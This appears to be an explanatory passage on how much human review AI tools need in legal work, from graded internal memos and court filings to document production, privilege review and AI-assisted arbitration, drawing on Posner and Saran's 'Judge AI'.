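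Whether a person needs to check an internal draft memo depends on what happens after the grader passes it. If a senior lawyer will still review the memo, the grader only helps decide where to look first, and checking flagged memos is enough at this stage. If the memo goes straight to a client after passing, the firm should check every memo unless it has tested the grader on several hundred subtle defects and the remaining expected loss is small. The firm should calculate that loss separately for a memo about a routine form and one about an expiring claim.

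A court filing needs a complete check because one invented or misrepresented case can lead to sanctions against the lawyer who signed it. A tool that reliably matched each proposition to the right passage would save time, but the lawyer would still need to read the passages and look for missing authority.

In document production, a sample can show whether the search as a whole was good enough if the sample includes documents that human reviewers rejected. Potentially privileged documents need individual checks because nobody can undo a disclosure.

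Every argument for human control applies to deciding a claim. The losing party needs reasons, someone has to be accountable, and similar cases should have similar outcomes. For close calls, Posner told his audience that he would want a person to "flip the coin", so that people can dispute the result. He also notes that courts belong to a larger system of appeals and public oversight that a model cannot easily replicate.

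Private dispute resolution may adopt AI sooner than courts. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving some low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing its decisions. An example might be a claim for a fixed refund when nobody disputes the dates or the amount. If the law allows it, a person could check a sample of such decisions and every one that a party challenges. This would require tests on real claims, including repeated runs, because the same file should produce the same result each time.
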